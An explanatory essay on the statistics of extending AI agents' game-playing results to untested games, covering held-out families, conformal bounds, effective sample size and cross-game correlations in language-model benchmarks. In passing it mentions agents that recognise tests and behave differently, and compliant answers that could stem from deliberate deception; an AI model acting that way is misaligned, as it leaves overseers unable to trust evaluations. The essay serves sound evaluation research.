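# Held-out game families and factorial designs as evidence about how an AI agent behaves in untested games

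## What is claimed when results are extended to untested games?

Researchers and developers test AI agents by placing them in games and recording what they do. An AI agent is a system, today usually a large language model with tools and instructions, that takes actions in pursuit of a goal. A game, in the economist's sense, is any situation in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. No tester can run every game, and an agent in use will meet many that nobody ran. To help predict how it will behave in those, a tester can hold back whole families of games and check predictions on them, or test combinations of features such as payoffs and opponents to see how they act together. How much support either design gives depends on the exact claim being made about the untested games.

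### The basic games

A game has players, actions, payoffs and information. Information is what a player knows when choosing, such as another player's earlier moves or whether another round will follow. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which language models play such games, starts from the simplest form. Each player acts once, at the same time as the others, and a payoff function gives every player a number for each combination of actions.

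In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story about prison sentences.

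In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can leave to chase a rabbit alone. Each hunter does best if both cooperate. The online text *Social Dilemmas* explains that cooperation therefore depends on how much each trusts the other to stay.

| What happens | Your payoff, prisoner's dilemma | Your payoff, stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 3 |
| You defect, the other cooperates | 3 | 2 |
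| Both defect | 1 | 1 |
| You cooperate, the other defects | 0 | 0 |

The two columns differ only in the order of the top two numbers, but that swap changes whether cooperating can be the better choice. In the stag hunt, if the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns 2p + (1 − p), so cooperating is better when p exceeds one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more whatever the value of p.

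A public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. In the example from *Some Classic Simultaneous-Move Games*, four players can put money into a pot that is doubled and split equally among them, so a dollar given is worth two dollars to the group and 50 cents to the giver. *Economic Games*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, reports that free-riding usually takes over among human players after several rounds unless they can pay to punish free-riders.

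In bargaining games, players try to agree on how to divide a gain that they lose if talks fail. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the Concordia contest, a 2024 competition for language-model agents. The contest included a haggling scenario in which two to four merchants negotiate prices over several rounds.

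Suppose a developer runs an agent in 200 games: prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and public goods games, with various stakes and opponents. The agent cooperates in 196 of them, and the developer announces that the agent "cooperates when both sides gain".

The record fits that description and others equally well. For example, the agent may cooperate when the prompt looks like a textbook dilemma, or when the stakes are points and not money. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, traces this difficulty to the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", a word for things that are green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. The two words lead to different predictions only for emeralds first examined after that date. Similarly, more games from the same narrow generator may never distinguish the developer's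 description from its rivals.

### Four kinds of untested game

Results extend most easily to a new game from a tested family, meaning a set of games grouped by a stated rule. If software generated the 200 games at random and will generate the next one in the same way, ordinary sampling theory applies. Cooperation in 196 of 200 independent draws gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 95% to 99% for the rate of cooperation. This also requires that nobody tuned the agent on those games. In the Concordia contest, the organisers made the held-out scenarios by varying the time, place and number of players within the same five settings and by adding new co-players. Even so, several entrants reported markedly higher scores on the published scenarios than on the held-out ones. Smith and colleagues think overfitting (tuning to the cases available) may be the reason, though the unfamiliar co-players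 could explain part of the difference.

Claims about a new combination of tested levels are harder to support. A factor is a feature that the tester varies, such as the stakes, and a level is one of its settings, such as "large". If the developer tried large stakes only against opponents who always cooperate, the agent may have met large stakes and met defectors, but never both together. Games from a generator that could not produce that pair give no direct evidence about it, so the developer has to argue that the two effects combine in a known way, such as by adding up. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which covers agents that learn by trial and error, gives a physical example. An agent trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. It has then met friction of 0.5 and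 gravity of 0.5, but never at the same time, and has had no reason to learn that the two can vary together.

Friction 1.1 with gravity 1.5 lies outside both ranges. The equivalent in games is a new level, such as stakes ten times larger than any tested, or a new family, such as bargaining if the developer never tested it. The survey ranks extension along an ordered factor, such as size, as easier than extension to a new value of an unordered factor. Game families are mostly unordered, since nothing obvious lies halfway between a prisoner's dilemma and bargaining. That ranking comes from agents with no other experience. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about bargaining and may cope well, but a tester who has never watched it bargain can't rely on that. The tester needs evidence that behaviour has carried over to other new families before, and a reason to think that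 the next one resembles them. Tewolde and colleagues give one warning from single-round games, where the older model GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three social dilemmas but free-rode about 80% of the time in the fourth, a public goods game.

The hardest features to account for are those that nobody thought to vary. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports an experiment in which nine models were told how similar their co-player was to them, from 0% to 100%, before playing a prisoner's dilemma, and such signals could induce cooperation. A suite whose prompts never mention similarity keeps this feature fixed without recording it, so any number of additional games from the same suite would not reveal that it matters. There are probably many such features, given that the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that additional information in the prompt sways models'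 play fairly easily.

Untested games can differ from the tested ones in format. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, point out that a model under test often reads a short description that spells out the relevant facts and lists a few options, while a deployed agent has to work out what is at stake from a stream of messages and files. They call their case preliminary and the question empirical, but a developer whose 200 games all printed a payoff table has no data on whether the format affects the agent's behavior.

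Reynolds lists four common ways to support extending a result: sampling the target cases directly, deliberately varying suspect features, replicating at genuinely new levels, and drawing on background knowledge about which differences matter. These match the four cases fairly well. Random sampling covers new draws, deliberate variation shows how tested levels combine, and replication bears on new families. Only background knowledge can help with the feature nobody considered, and only if somebody already suspects that feature.

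### Which games, and how often?

To check the developer's claim, someone must know its target population: the games it covers, with their frequencies. The average rate of cooperation is

R = Σ w(f) · r(f),

where w(f) is the share of family f in the population and r(f) is the agent's rate of cooperation within it. Say the agent cooperates in 99% of two-player games and 60% of larger ones. If nine games in ten have two players, R is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.60, or about 95%. If only three in ten do, R is about 72%. Nothing about the agent has changed. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, make this complaint about current tests of AI tendencies, which often compress behaviour into one figure that depends on the benchmark's mix of situations.

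The claim that an agent cooperates "when both sides gain" can't be checked unless it specifies a population of games. Without one, nobody can draw a fair sample, and the developer can dismiss any defection by saying the game was of the wrong sort. The phrase also leaves the baseline for a gain undefined. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players gain by cooperating if the baseline is mutual defection (2 instead of 1), but both lose if it is what each could get by defecting on a cooperator (2 instead of 3). Under the second baseline, the claim doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma.

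*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that a study state the population, task, context and AI implementation for which its findings should hold. The implementation matters because providers update models under unchanged names, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes. A claim about "the agent" may therefore be applied to a different version from the one tested.

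*A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021) sets out the assumptions needed to carry an average from a medical or policy trial to a target population, and they translate readily to games. Every relevant kind of game in the population must have had some chance of entering the test. A new family violates this assumption, although a model of how effects combine can sometimes fill the gap, as researchers usually hope it will for untested combinations. The agent must also behave the same way in tested and untested games that match on the recorded features. This fails if an unnoticed feature changes behaviour and is more common in one group than the other. Being in the study must not itself alter the outcome, an assumption that fails if an agent recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

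### An average, a worst case or a disposition

Even when the population of games is specified, "cooperates when both sides gain" can be read in at least three ways. As a claim about the average, it means that the agent cooperates in some high share of the games, and the 196 successes are direct evidence about this.

If the extended result is a claim about the worst case, it means that no game in the population makes the agent defect. One defection refutes this, and the developer has already observed four. Even 200 tests without a defection would not have established it, because an agent that defects in one game in a thousand passes 200 random tests with probability 0.999²⁰⁰, about 82%. Establishing it requires either running every game or an argument about the structure of the population. The worst-case claim matters most where a single failure can do serious harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and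 Young observe that for a property like safety, a few deviations may weigh heavily on the overall verdict. A buyer would most need to know if all four defections came at the largest stakes, but the 98% average would not show this.

The developer may instead mean that the agent has a disposition, a stable tendency that produces the cooperation and will keep producing it in new settings. This is the strongest claim about untested games, and the one the behavioural record supports least directly. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that outputs under sampled conditions do not identify the disposition behind them, because the same compliant answer could come from a stable grasp of the value, a reaction to cues that the agent is being tested, or deliberate deception. Each of these would lead to different behaviour in other settings.

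The evidence for dispositions is partial. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that models which were more cautious in navigation tasks remained so in medical triage and finance. A buyer can use a stable ranking to predict which of two models will be more cautious, but not how cautious either will be. *EigenBench* (2025) crossed five models with five persona instructions, such as "utilitarian" or "corporate", and scored all 25 combinations on a measure of value alignment. The persona explained 79% of the variance in the scores and the model 21%. The paper interprets the 21% as a sign of dispositions that persist across prompts. That is reasonable, but the 79% probably matters more for predicting how an agent will behave under instructions written by someone else.

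### Being able to cooperate and tending to

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young define a capability as, roughly, what a system would usually succeed at if it tried, and a propensity as what it tends to do. A model can have a capability without the matching propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines cooperativeness as a tendency to prefer joint outcomes and competitiveness as a tendency to prefer relative advantage. It treats the two as separate because an agent can be high on both, as in team games.

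The two also relate to success differently. More capability should never hurt, whereas a tendency can be too strong as well as too weak: an agent that always cooperates will lose steadily to one that always defects. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues model this with a hill-shaped curve,

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)),

in which θ is the agent's position on the scale of the tendency, l and u are the limits between which the task rewards it, σ is a function that climbs smoothly from 0 to 1, a sets how steep the sides are, and A scales the peak to 1. Tendencies estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. The four tendencies in the study did not include cooperativeness, however, and the researchers had used prompts to push the models towards one extreme or the other.

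Many game benchmarks measure something closer to capability. Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own total points. The newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, almost always defected in single-round dilemmas, which is the correct choice in a prisoner's dilemma under that instruction. When players could sign contracts that moved payments between them, the same set of models recovered about 80% of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with 7% without any such mechanism. The models can evidently cooperate when it raises their score, but these runs don't show what they would do if they hadn't been told to maximise anything.

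A developer also cannot assume that the tendency to cooperate grows with the capability. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models with stronger reasoning cooperated less in public goods games. Tewolde and colleagues report that two newer models without a reasoning mode also defected, so reasoning may not be the whole cause.

For the 196 games, the wording of the instructions matters as much as the number of games. If the developer told the agent to maximise joint earnings, the result shows mainly that it can follow that instruction competently. It doesn't test how the agent behaves when a customer tells it to maximise profit.

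## What does leaving out one family of games show?

A developer has tested an agent in 200 prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and public goods games, and it cooperated in 196 of them. The developer has no record of how the agent bargains. One way to judge how well the results predict behavior in a new family is to treat a tested family as if it were new. The developer predicts how the agent will behave in the public goods games using only the results from the other two families, then compares the prediction with what the agent did. Leave-one-family-out repeats this for every family.

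Leaving out one family of games is a form of cross-validation, a standard check on prediction rules that *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes. The analyst splits the data into parts, fits the rule on all but one, measures its error on the remaining part, and repeats until every part has been the test part once. If the parts are random, each contains some games from every family, and the average error estimates how well the rule predicts new games from those same families. Splitting by family instead estimates how well the rule predicts games from a new family, where it usually does worse.

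### What gets fitted again

The procedure supports different claims depending on what the tester refits each time.

A developer with 12 families of games can train an agent on 11 of them, test it on the twelfth, and repeat this until each family has been left out once. This produces 12 agents, but the developer normally releases another one, trained on all 12 families. Good scores are therefore evidence that the training method tends to produce agents that can cope with a family they haven't trained on. They are only indirect evidence about the released agent, which could have a quirk that none of the 12 had.

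A developer could rarely afford to repeat all of a language model's training 12 times and would probably repeat only the last stage. Each of the 12 agents would then already have been trained on text about the family left out of its last stage. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists this kind of pretraining as one way information about test data can leak into a model. Another is choosing between models by their test results. A developer who tries ten training recipes and keeps the one with the best leave-one-family-out score has used every family to build the agent, even though each round of training left one out.

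A tester can instead keep the agent fixed and refit a predictor of its behaviour. The predictor might be a regression that estimates the agent's rate of cooperation from the payoffs, the number of players and the type of opponent. The tester fits it to the agent's record in 11 families, predicts the twelfth, and repeats this until each family has been left out once. All 12 rounds concern the same agent, but the score measures the predictor's accuracy. An agent that defects in every public goods game may be easy to predict, so a low error means that people can rely on the predictions, not that the agent cooperates.

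In the third procedure, the tester runs the finished agent, without refitting it, on families that played no part in building it. This gives the most direct evidence about the agent itself. The Concordia contest did this only in part, because its held-out scenarios were variations on the published settings. For a language model, it is hard to show that a family was really absent. A developer can document that nobody tuned the agent on bargaining games, but can hardly claim that it has never read about bargaining. The tester also has to define the families so that the held-out one isn't a reworded copy of another.

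### A range for the error in a new family

Predictions for any one left-out family may be accurate by luck. Wu's dissertation, *Computational Methods in Economics* (2026), shows how to combine many such tests into a range for the error in an untested family, in a chapter written with Isaiah Andrews, Drew Fudenberg, Lihua Lei and Annie Liang. The chapter deals with "domains" in general, such as groups of experimental subjects or Indian villages, and a game family can also serve as a domain.

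Suppose a tester has data from n families and wants to assess a procedure that fits a predictor on r of them. The transfer error is the average loss when that predictor is applied to a family outside the r. With 20 families and r = 1, the tester fits on each family alone and predicts each of the other 19, which gives 380 errors. The tester pools and sorts them and finds the τ-quantile, the smallest value that at least a share τ of the errors don't exceed. For a predictor fitted on one of the tested families, chosen at random, and then applied to a new family, the guarantee is

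P(new error ≤ τ-quantile of the pooled errors) ≥ τ(n − r)/(n + 1).

With 20 families, r = 1 and τ = 0.95, this comes to 0.95 × 19/21, or about 86%.

The guarantee requires tested and untested families to be exchangeable, meaning that relabelling them would not change their joint probability. A tester can ensure this by drawing the tested families and the new one at random from the same pool. The families need not resemble one another, and the guarantee holds for any kind of predictor.

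The proof for r = 1 uses a table of transfer errors that includes the new family. Each of the n + 1 rows is a family used for fitting, and each of the n + 1 columns is a family predicted. The diagonal is empty, so the table has n(n + 1) errors, and under exchangeability the new error is equally likely to be any of them. The tester can't see the new family's row or column, which leaves n(n − 1) visible errors, a share (n − 1)/(n + 1) of the table. At least a share τ of the visible errors are at or below the tester's quantile, so at least τ(n − 1)/(n + 1) of the full table is too, even if every hidden error is larger. This holds whichever family is hidden, so an error picked at random from the table falls at or below the quantile with at least that probability. For larger r, the same count gives a visible share of (n − r)/(n + 1).

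Under the formula, literal leave-one-family-out gives a weak guarantee. Fitting on all families but one means r = n − 1, so the guarantee shrinks to τ/(n + 1), which is less than 5% with 20 families. Each test then involves 20 of the 21 families in the imagined table, 19 for fitting and one for prediction. Only one such group of 20 leaves out the new family, so the tester can see very little of the table. The average leave-one-family-out error may still be a good estimate, but exchangeability alone doesn't guarantee it. Wu notes that restricting the predictor might allow the tester to fit on more of the data, but would exclude the flexible machine-learning methods that people often want to assess.

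A tester who wants the guarantee has to fit the predictor on fewer families. With 40 families and r = 5, the guarantee is 0.95 × 35/41, or about 81%. The tester can also fit the predictor once, on families reserved for that purpose, and use the rest only for scoring. The predictor is then fixed in advance, and r = 0 for the remaining families.

### Which predictors carry over

Wu and the four co-authors applied the method to people's choices between lotteries. They predicted certainty equivalents, the sure amounts of money that people value as much as given lotteries. They treated each of 44 subject pools from 14 published papers as a domain. The study compared two economic models, expected utility and prospect theory, with two general-purpose learning algorithms. Prospect theory allows for people misjudging probabilities and treating gains and losses differently. One of the algorithms was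 a random forest, which averages many decision trees and assumes nothing about how people value risk.

When the researchers fitted and tested within the same pool, both algorithms beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 pools. The margin was small, with prospect theory's error averaging 1.06 times the random forest's.

The order reversed when the researchers fitted the methods on one pool and predicted another. The 95th percentile of the transfer errors was roughly twice as high for the algorithms as for the economic models. Some pools are harder to predict than others, so they also divided each transfer error by the lowest error that any method achieved when fitted directly to the target pool. A ratio of 1 means that fitting elsewhere added no error. The gap was wider on this measure, but the ranges for the two kinds of method overlapped. The random forest's error was sometimes much higher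 than prospect theory's, but rarely much lower.

The joint paper appeared in the proceedings of the 2025 ACM Conference on Economics and Computation, and the dissertation contains a newer version with a stronger result for two-sided ranges. In the newer version, the range from the (1 − τ)-quantile to the τ-quantile covers a new error with probability at least (2τ − 1)(n − r)/(n + 1). With 44 pools, this probability is at least 86% for the 5th-to-95th percentile range, compared with 81% under the earlier formula.

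A further test counts against overfitting as the main cause of the algorithms' errors. Thirty of the pools came from a single study of different countries, in which nearly all subjects put a value on the same lotteries. When the researchers transferred only between those pools, the ranges of raw error were indistinguishable across methods. They then regrouped the same data so that each of 24 lotteries was its own domain, which meant that the test lotteries differed from the training lotteries. In that test, the economic models did far better than the algorithms.

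Wu illustrates this with a person who values an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. An expected-utility model and a decision tree can both fit this one observation exactly. For a new lottery that pays $20 with probability 1/10 and $10 otherwise, the expected-utility model predicts about $10.80, close to the true answer of $11. The tree still predicts $3, although nobody should accept $3 in place of a lottery that pays at least $10.

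The same contrast could easily arise with game families. A tester might predict an agent's cooperation with a rule about how it weighs its own payoff against the other player's, or with a flexible algorithm that has learned which prompts preceded cooperation. If the new family puts familiar payoffs in a different story, the two may predict equally well. If the payoffs have a new structure, the rule is the better choice, as long as it is roughly right. The lottery study doesn't show that such a rule would be roughly right for an AI agent, because its subjects were people and its task involved no other players. Liang, one of its co-authors, writes that more empirical work is needed to learn how broadly its result applies. The study does show that the better predictor within families can be the worse one across them, so within-family accuracy is a poor basis for choosing how to predict behaviour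 in new families.

The choice of domain also affects how many domains the tester has. If pools from the same paper resemble each other, treating all 44 as exchangeable is doubtful. The researchers repeated the analysis with each of the 14 papers as one domain, and the algorithms again transferred worse, but the guarantee for the same percentile range fell to 0.9 × 13/15, or 78%. A tester who counts six wordings of the prisoner's dilemma as six families gets a higher guarantee from the formula, but it applies only to further wordings of that game.

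### One more family for a finished agent

A finished agent needs no fitting, so r = 0. The tester gives the agent one score per family, such as the share of episodes (single plays of a game) in which it defects. Wu points out that when r = 0, the guarantee becomes the standard one from conformal inference, a branch of statistics that builds prediction ranges by assuming only exchangeability.

The derivation is short. Suppose the tester has scores from n families and will draw one more. If all n + 1 are exchangeable, each is equally likely to have the worst score, so the new one is the worst with probability 1/(n + 1). Ties can only help. It follows that

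P(new family is no worse than the worst so far) ≥ n/(n + 1).

With 19 families, this probability is 19/20, or 95%. If the agent's worst result was defecting in 12% of episodes, the tester can predict with 95% confidence that it will defect in at most 12% of episodes in a twentieth family with the same number of episodes. If one bad family makes this limit too high to be useful, the tester can use the second-worst result instead, but then needs 39 families for the same 95%.

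This claim covers only one new family, and an agent in use will probably meet several. If n tested families and m new ones are exchangeable, the worst of them all is among the tested ones with probability n/(n + m). So after 19 tested families, the chance that none of the next ten is worse than the worst so far is only guaranteed to be 19/29, about 66%. Raising that to 95% would take 190 tested families.

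The 95% also describes the whole procedure of drawing 19 families, testing the agent and then drawing another family. If a developer tests fifty versions of an agent on the same 19 families and releases the one whose worst score is best, the 95% doesn't apply to that version, because the developer used those families to select it and they are no longer held out.

### When the new family comes from somewhere else

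Exchangeability is a strong assumption for games because testers tend to choose families that are well known or easy to score, and the situations an agent meets in use are not drawn from the same list. Wu mentions a similar problem in field experiments on energy conservation, where the participating sites had characteristics related to how well the programme worked.

Liang describes a simple game-theory model of how people play, which assumes that each player picks the best reply to an opponent who chooses at random. The model predicted behaviour in existing laboratory games very well. Fudenberg and Liang then trained an algorithm to recognise games in which the model would do badly, generated new games of that kind, and had people play them. The model predicted play in these games poorly, although the players' choices still followed a consistent pattern that another model explained better.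 The original laboratory games may have shared a structure that made behaviour in them easy for the model to predict. If so, leaving out one game at a time could not have revealed the model's weakness, because the omitted game would have had the same structure as the rest.

A tester can allow for some mismatch by assuming a limit on its size. Let the density ratio ω be how common a kind of family is in the target population divided by how common it is in the population the tester draws from. A tester who knows ω can correct for the mismatch by weighting each family's errors by ω. More often, the tester can only assume that ω lies between 1/Γ and Γ for some number Γ. With Γ = 2, every kind of family is between half and twice as common in use as in testing.

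For a finished agent, the guarantee then becomes

P(new family is no worse than the worst so far) ≥ n/(n + Γ²).

To see why, suppose we don't know which of the n + 1 families is the new one. Under exchangeability, each was equally likely to be the new one, but now each family's probability is proportional to its weight ω. In the least favourable case for the tester, the worst family has the largest possible weight, Γ, and the n others have the smallest, 1/Γ. The worst family is then the new one with probability Γ/(Γ + n/Γ) = Γ²/(n + Γ²).

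With Γ = 2, the guarantee from 19 families falls from 95% to 19/23, or 83%, and getting back to 95% takes 76 families. The number needed is 19Γ², so Γ = 3 requires 171. Γ has to come from knowledge of how the tester chose the families and where the agent will work, because the scores alone don't determine it. If the target population includes a kind of family that could never have entered the test, no finite Γ is large enough and there is no guarantee.

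A comparison between two predictors can hold under more uncertainty than a guarantee about either one. In the lottery study, prospect theory's upper limit on transfer error, calculated under the least favourable weights, was no higher than the random forest's for every value of Γ, at the median and every higher quantile. Wu treats this as a way of ranking methods and doesn't attach a probability to it. A tester who can't justify any value of Γ could still use such a comparison to decide which predictor to trust more.

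### When no family fails

Developers often report that an agent passed in every family tested. Suppose a family counts as failed if the agent defects in more than 10% of its episodes, and the tester draws n families independently from a large population. If a share p of that population would fail, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving gives the largest share of failing families that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

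p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Families tested, none failing | Next family no worse than the worst so far: probability at least | The same with Γ = 2 | Share of families that could fail, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 43% | 63% |
| 10 | 91% | 71% | 26% |
| 20 | 95% | 83% | 14% |
| 59 | 98% | 94% | just under 5% |
| 76 | 99% | 95% | 4% |

A tester needs 19 families to say with 95% probability that the next one will be no worse than the worst so far, but 59 to say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of families fail. The first number is smaller because its probability is an average over many possible draws of test families. With 19 families, the share of the population that is worse than the worst tested family is at most 5% on average, but in one draw in twenty it can exceed 14%. A buyer has only one test record and can't know whether the draw was lucky, so the last column is more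 relevant if the agent will meet many new families.

The last column also assumes that the tested families represent the target population. If some kinds of family can be up to twice as common in use as in testing (a density ratio of 2), the share of families in which the agent could fail doubles. Finding no failures in 20 families is then compatible with the agent failing in up to 28% of families in use.

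The developer with 200 games has only three families of games. Even if those families had been chosen at random, which they were not, an agent with no failures in any of the three could still fail in most families.

### Why more episodes don't replace families

Running more episodes usually takes less work than designing another family, so a tester with ten families may run each one 100 times and report a sample of 1,000. The more alike episodes from the same family are, the less information those 1,000 episodes contain. The intra-family correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is 0 if knowing the family doesn't help predict an episode's result, and 1 if all episodes in a family have the same result.

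In standard sampling theory, the average of n families with m episodes each has a variance 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as the average of the same number of independent episodes. The effective sample size is therefore

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With n = 10, m = 100 and ρ = 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7, so the 1,000 episodes give about as much information as 33 independent ones. If the agent cooperated in 80% of them, the correct 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points if all 1,000 episodes were treated as independent.

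Running more episodes in the same families barely increases the effective sample size. As m grows, it approaches n/ρ, which is 33.3 here, and 100 episodes in each of the ten families already bring it close to that limit. Spreading the same 1,000 episodes over 100 families, with ten in each, would give an effective sample size of about 270.

Those 33 episodes apply only to the average rate of cooperation. For a claim about the next family, or about the share of families that fail, the sample size is still ten. Wu makes a similar distinction for transfer error. Adding observations per domain changes the quantity being measured, because a predictor fitted on more data is a different predictor. Adding domains lets the analyst estimate the distribution of the same quantity more precisely, but the range doesn't shrink to a point, because families differ.

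More episodes still help measure each family, because a tester who runs only five per family could easily miss an agent that defects one time in six. But the developer's 95% to 99% interval holds only for further games from the same three families in the same proportions. If ρ were 0.3 in the developer's games too, the 200 games would provide less evidence about families in general than ten independent games would. Three families are too few to estimate ρ with any confidence.

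## Does behaviour in one kind of game predict behaviour in another?

A developer who has tested an agent only in prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and public goods games could still predict how it will bargain, if behaviour in those games is reliably linked to bargaining behaviour. Researchers studying people and language models have found some strong links, but mostly between games that closely resemble each other.

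### People who give and people who punish

Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand argued in 2014 that people have a "cooperative phenotype", a general and stable inclination to give something up to help others. Their cooperation games included the public goods game, the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to give a passive partner, and the trust game, in which one player sends money and the other decides how much to return. In their punishment games, players could give up money to make someone who had behaved unfairly lose some too.

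According to the summary of the findings in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025), people behaved consistently across the cooperation games and across the punishment games, and these tendencies correlated with how they treated others in real life. But willingness to give did not correlate with willingness to punish. Someone's contribution to a public pot therefore helps predict what they will give a stranger, but not whether they will pay to punish a free-rider.

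Similar averages in two games don't show that behaviour in one predicts behaviour in the other. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) cites meta-analyses in which people cooperated in about 37% of single-round prisoner's dilemmas and contributed about 38% of their money in public goods games. These averages could be just as close if the people who cooperated in one game were not the ones who contributed in the other. To find a link, researchers have to observe the same people or models in both games.

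### Giving, cooperating and punishing in language models

Li and Shirado did this with eight models from 2024 and early 2025. The models came in four pairs, each with one model that reasons at length before answering and one that doesn't. They adapted six games from the 2014 study, replacing the trust game with a prisoner's dilemma. Each model played a single-round version of each game 100 times, without being told what to aim for.

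| Model | Share given away, dictator game | Cooperated, prisoner's dilemma | Cooperated, public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100% | 99% |
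| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking (reasoning) | 32% | 96% | 93% |

Seven of the eight models cooperated at nearly the same rate in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, with a gap of at most four percentage points. Across all eight, the correlation between the two cooperation rates is 0.99. The correlation between cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and giving in the dictator game is only about 0.35, though eight models are too few for a precise figure. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave away half its points in the dictator game but almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma.

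The near-perfect match is probably due largely to the similarity of the prompts. In both games, the model starts with 100 points and chooses between Option A, which doubles the points for others or for the group, and Option B, which keeps them. The link between behaviour in different games also seems to depend on the instructions. When Tewolde and colleagues told GPT-4o to maximise its own points, it cooperated much less in the public goods game than in other dilemmas.

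The effect of reasoning carried over more widely. In all four pairs, the reasoning model gave or cooperated less in all three games, although DeepSeek's drop from 3% to 0% could easily be chance. The size of the effect varied greatly between pairs. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation was 79 points lower in o1 than in GPT-4o, but only four points lower when Claude used extended thinking. To test whether reasoning itself was responsible, Li and Shirado had GPT-4o work through a set number of steps before choosing in the public goods game. It cooperated 96% of the time with no steps and 33% with 15.

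Cooperation did not predict punishment in the models either. In one game, the model could give up 6 points to take 30 from a partner who had failed to return its generosity. In another, it could give up the same number of points to punish someone who had taken points from a third player. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma or the public goods game, but it punished in 79% of runs of the first punishment game and in every run of the second. GPT-4o nearly always cooperated, and it punished in 13% of runs of the first and 98% of the second. So GPT-4o did not show the consistency across punishment games that people did.

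### Cooperation, trust and bargaining in 25 models

Affonso tested more recent models in many more games, using 25 models from seven developers and 38 games. The games included auctions, trust games and bargaining, and most lasted ten rounds. The prompts used neutral labels such as "Option J" instead of "cooperate" and included the number of rounds.

The models differed most in cooperation. Across ten cooperation games, the average rate ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. But the two models faced different opponents. Nine of the larger models, including Opus, played only against fixed strategies such as "always defect" or tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. The other 16, including GPT-5 Nano, also played each other. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate among those 16, at 56.8%.

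Opponents matter because many of the models reciprocate. Opus cooperated after 93% of its opponents' cooperative moves and after 4.5% of their defections, and 72% of the moves it responded to were cooperative. If only half had been, and it had responded the same way, its cooperation rate would have been about 49% (0.5 × 93% + 0.5 × 4.5%). GPT-5 Nano rarely cooperated after either kind of move, so the two models clearly differ, but the 48-fold figure partly reflects which opponents they faced.

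Affonso reports that trust followed a similar pattern to cooperation. The trust index, which runs from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5. But the pattern is fragile, because the correlation between cooperation and trust in the seven developers' published averages is about 0.8 without Meta and 0.1 with it. Cooperation would predict trust well for most developers but badly for Meta, whose only model, LLaMA 3.3 70B, cooperated just 20% of the time but had a trust index of 0.59.

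Affonso concludes that cooperation and tough bargaining are independent, because models demanded between 32% and 51% of the pie regardless of how much they cooperated. The evidence is thin, because that range comes from games between models, which the most cooperative models never played, and Affonso gives no correlation. Affonso also notes that OpenAI's newest models, some of which rarely cooperate, demanded more than Anthropic's models, which suggests some link. The developer therefore can't use these results to predict how hard a cooperative agent will bargain.

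The models' scores differed much less in competitive and coordination games. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, was 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for the depth of strategic reasoning. A tester could therefore guess a new model's score in those games fairly well from other models' scores, but couldn't use scores that differ so little to predict which models will cooperate.

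The developer would be a poor guide to cooperation in many individual models, although Affonso calls it the main predictor. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 53.7% across OpenAI's eight models and from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's six. From one version to the next, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

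### One round and ten rounds

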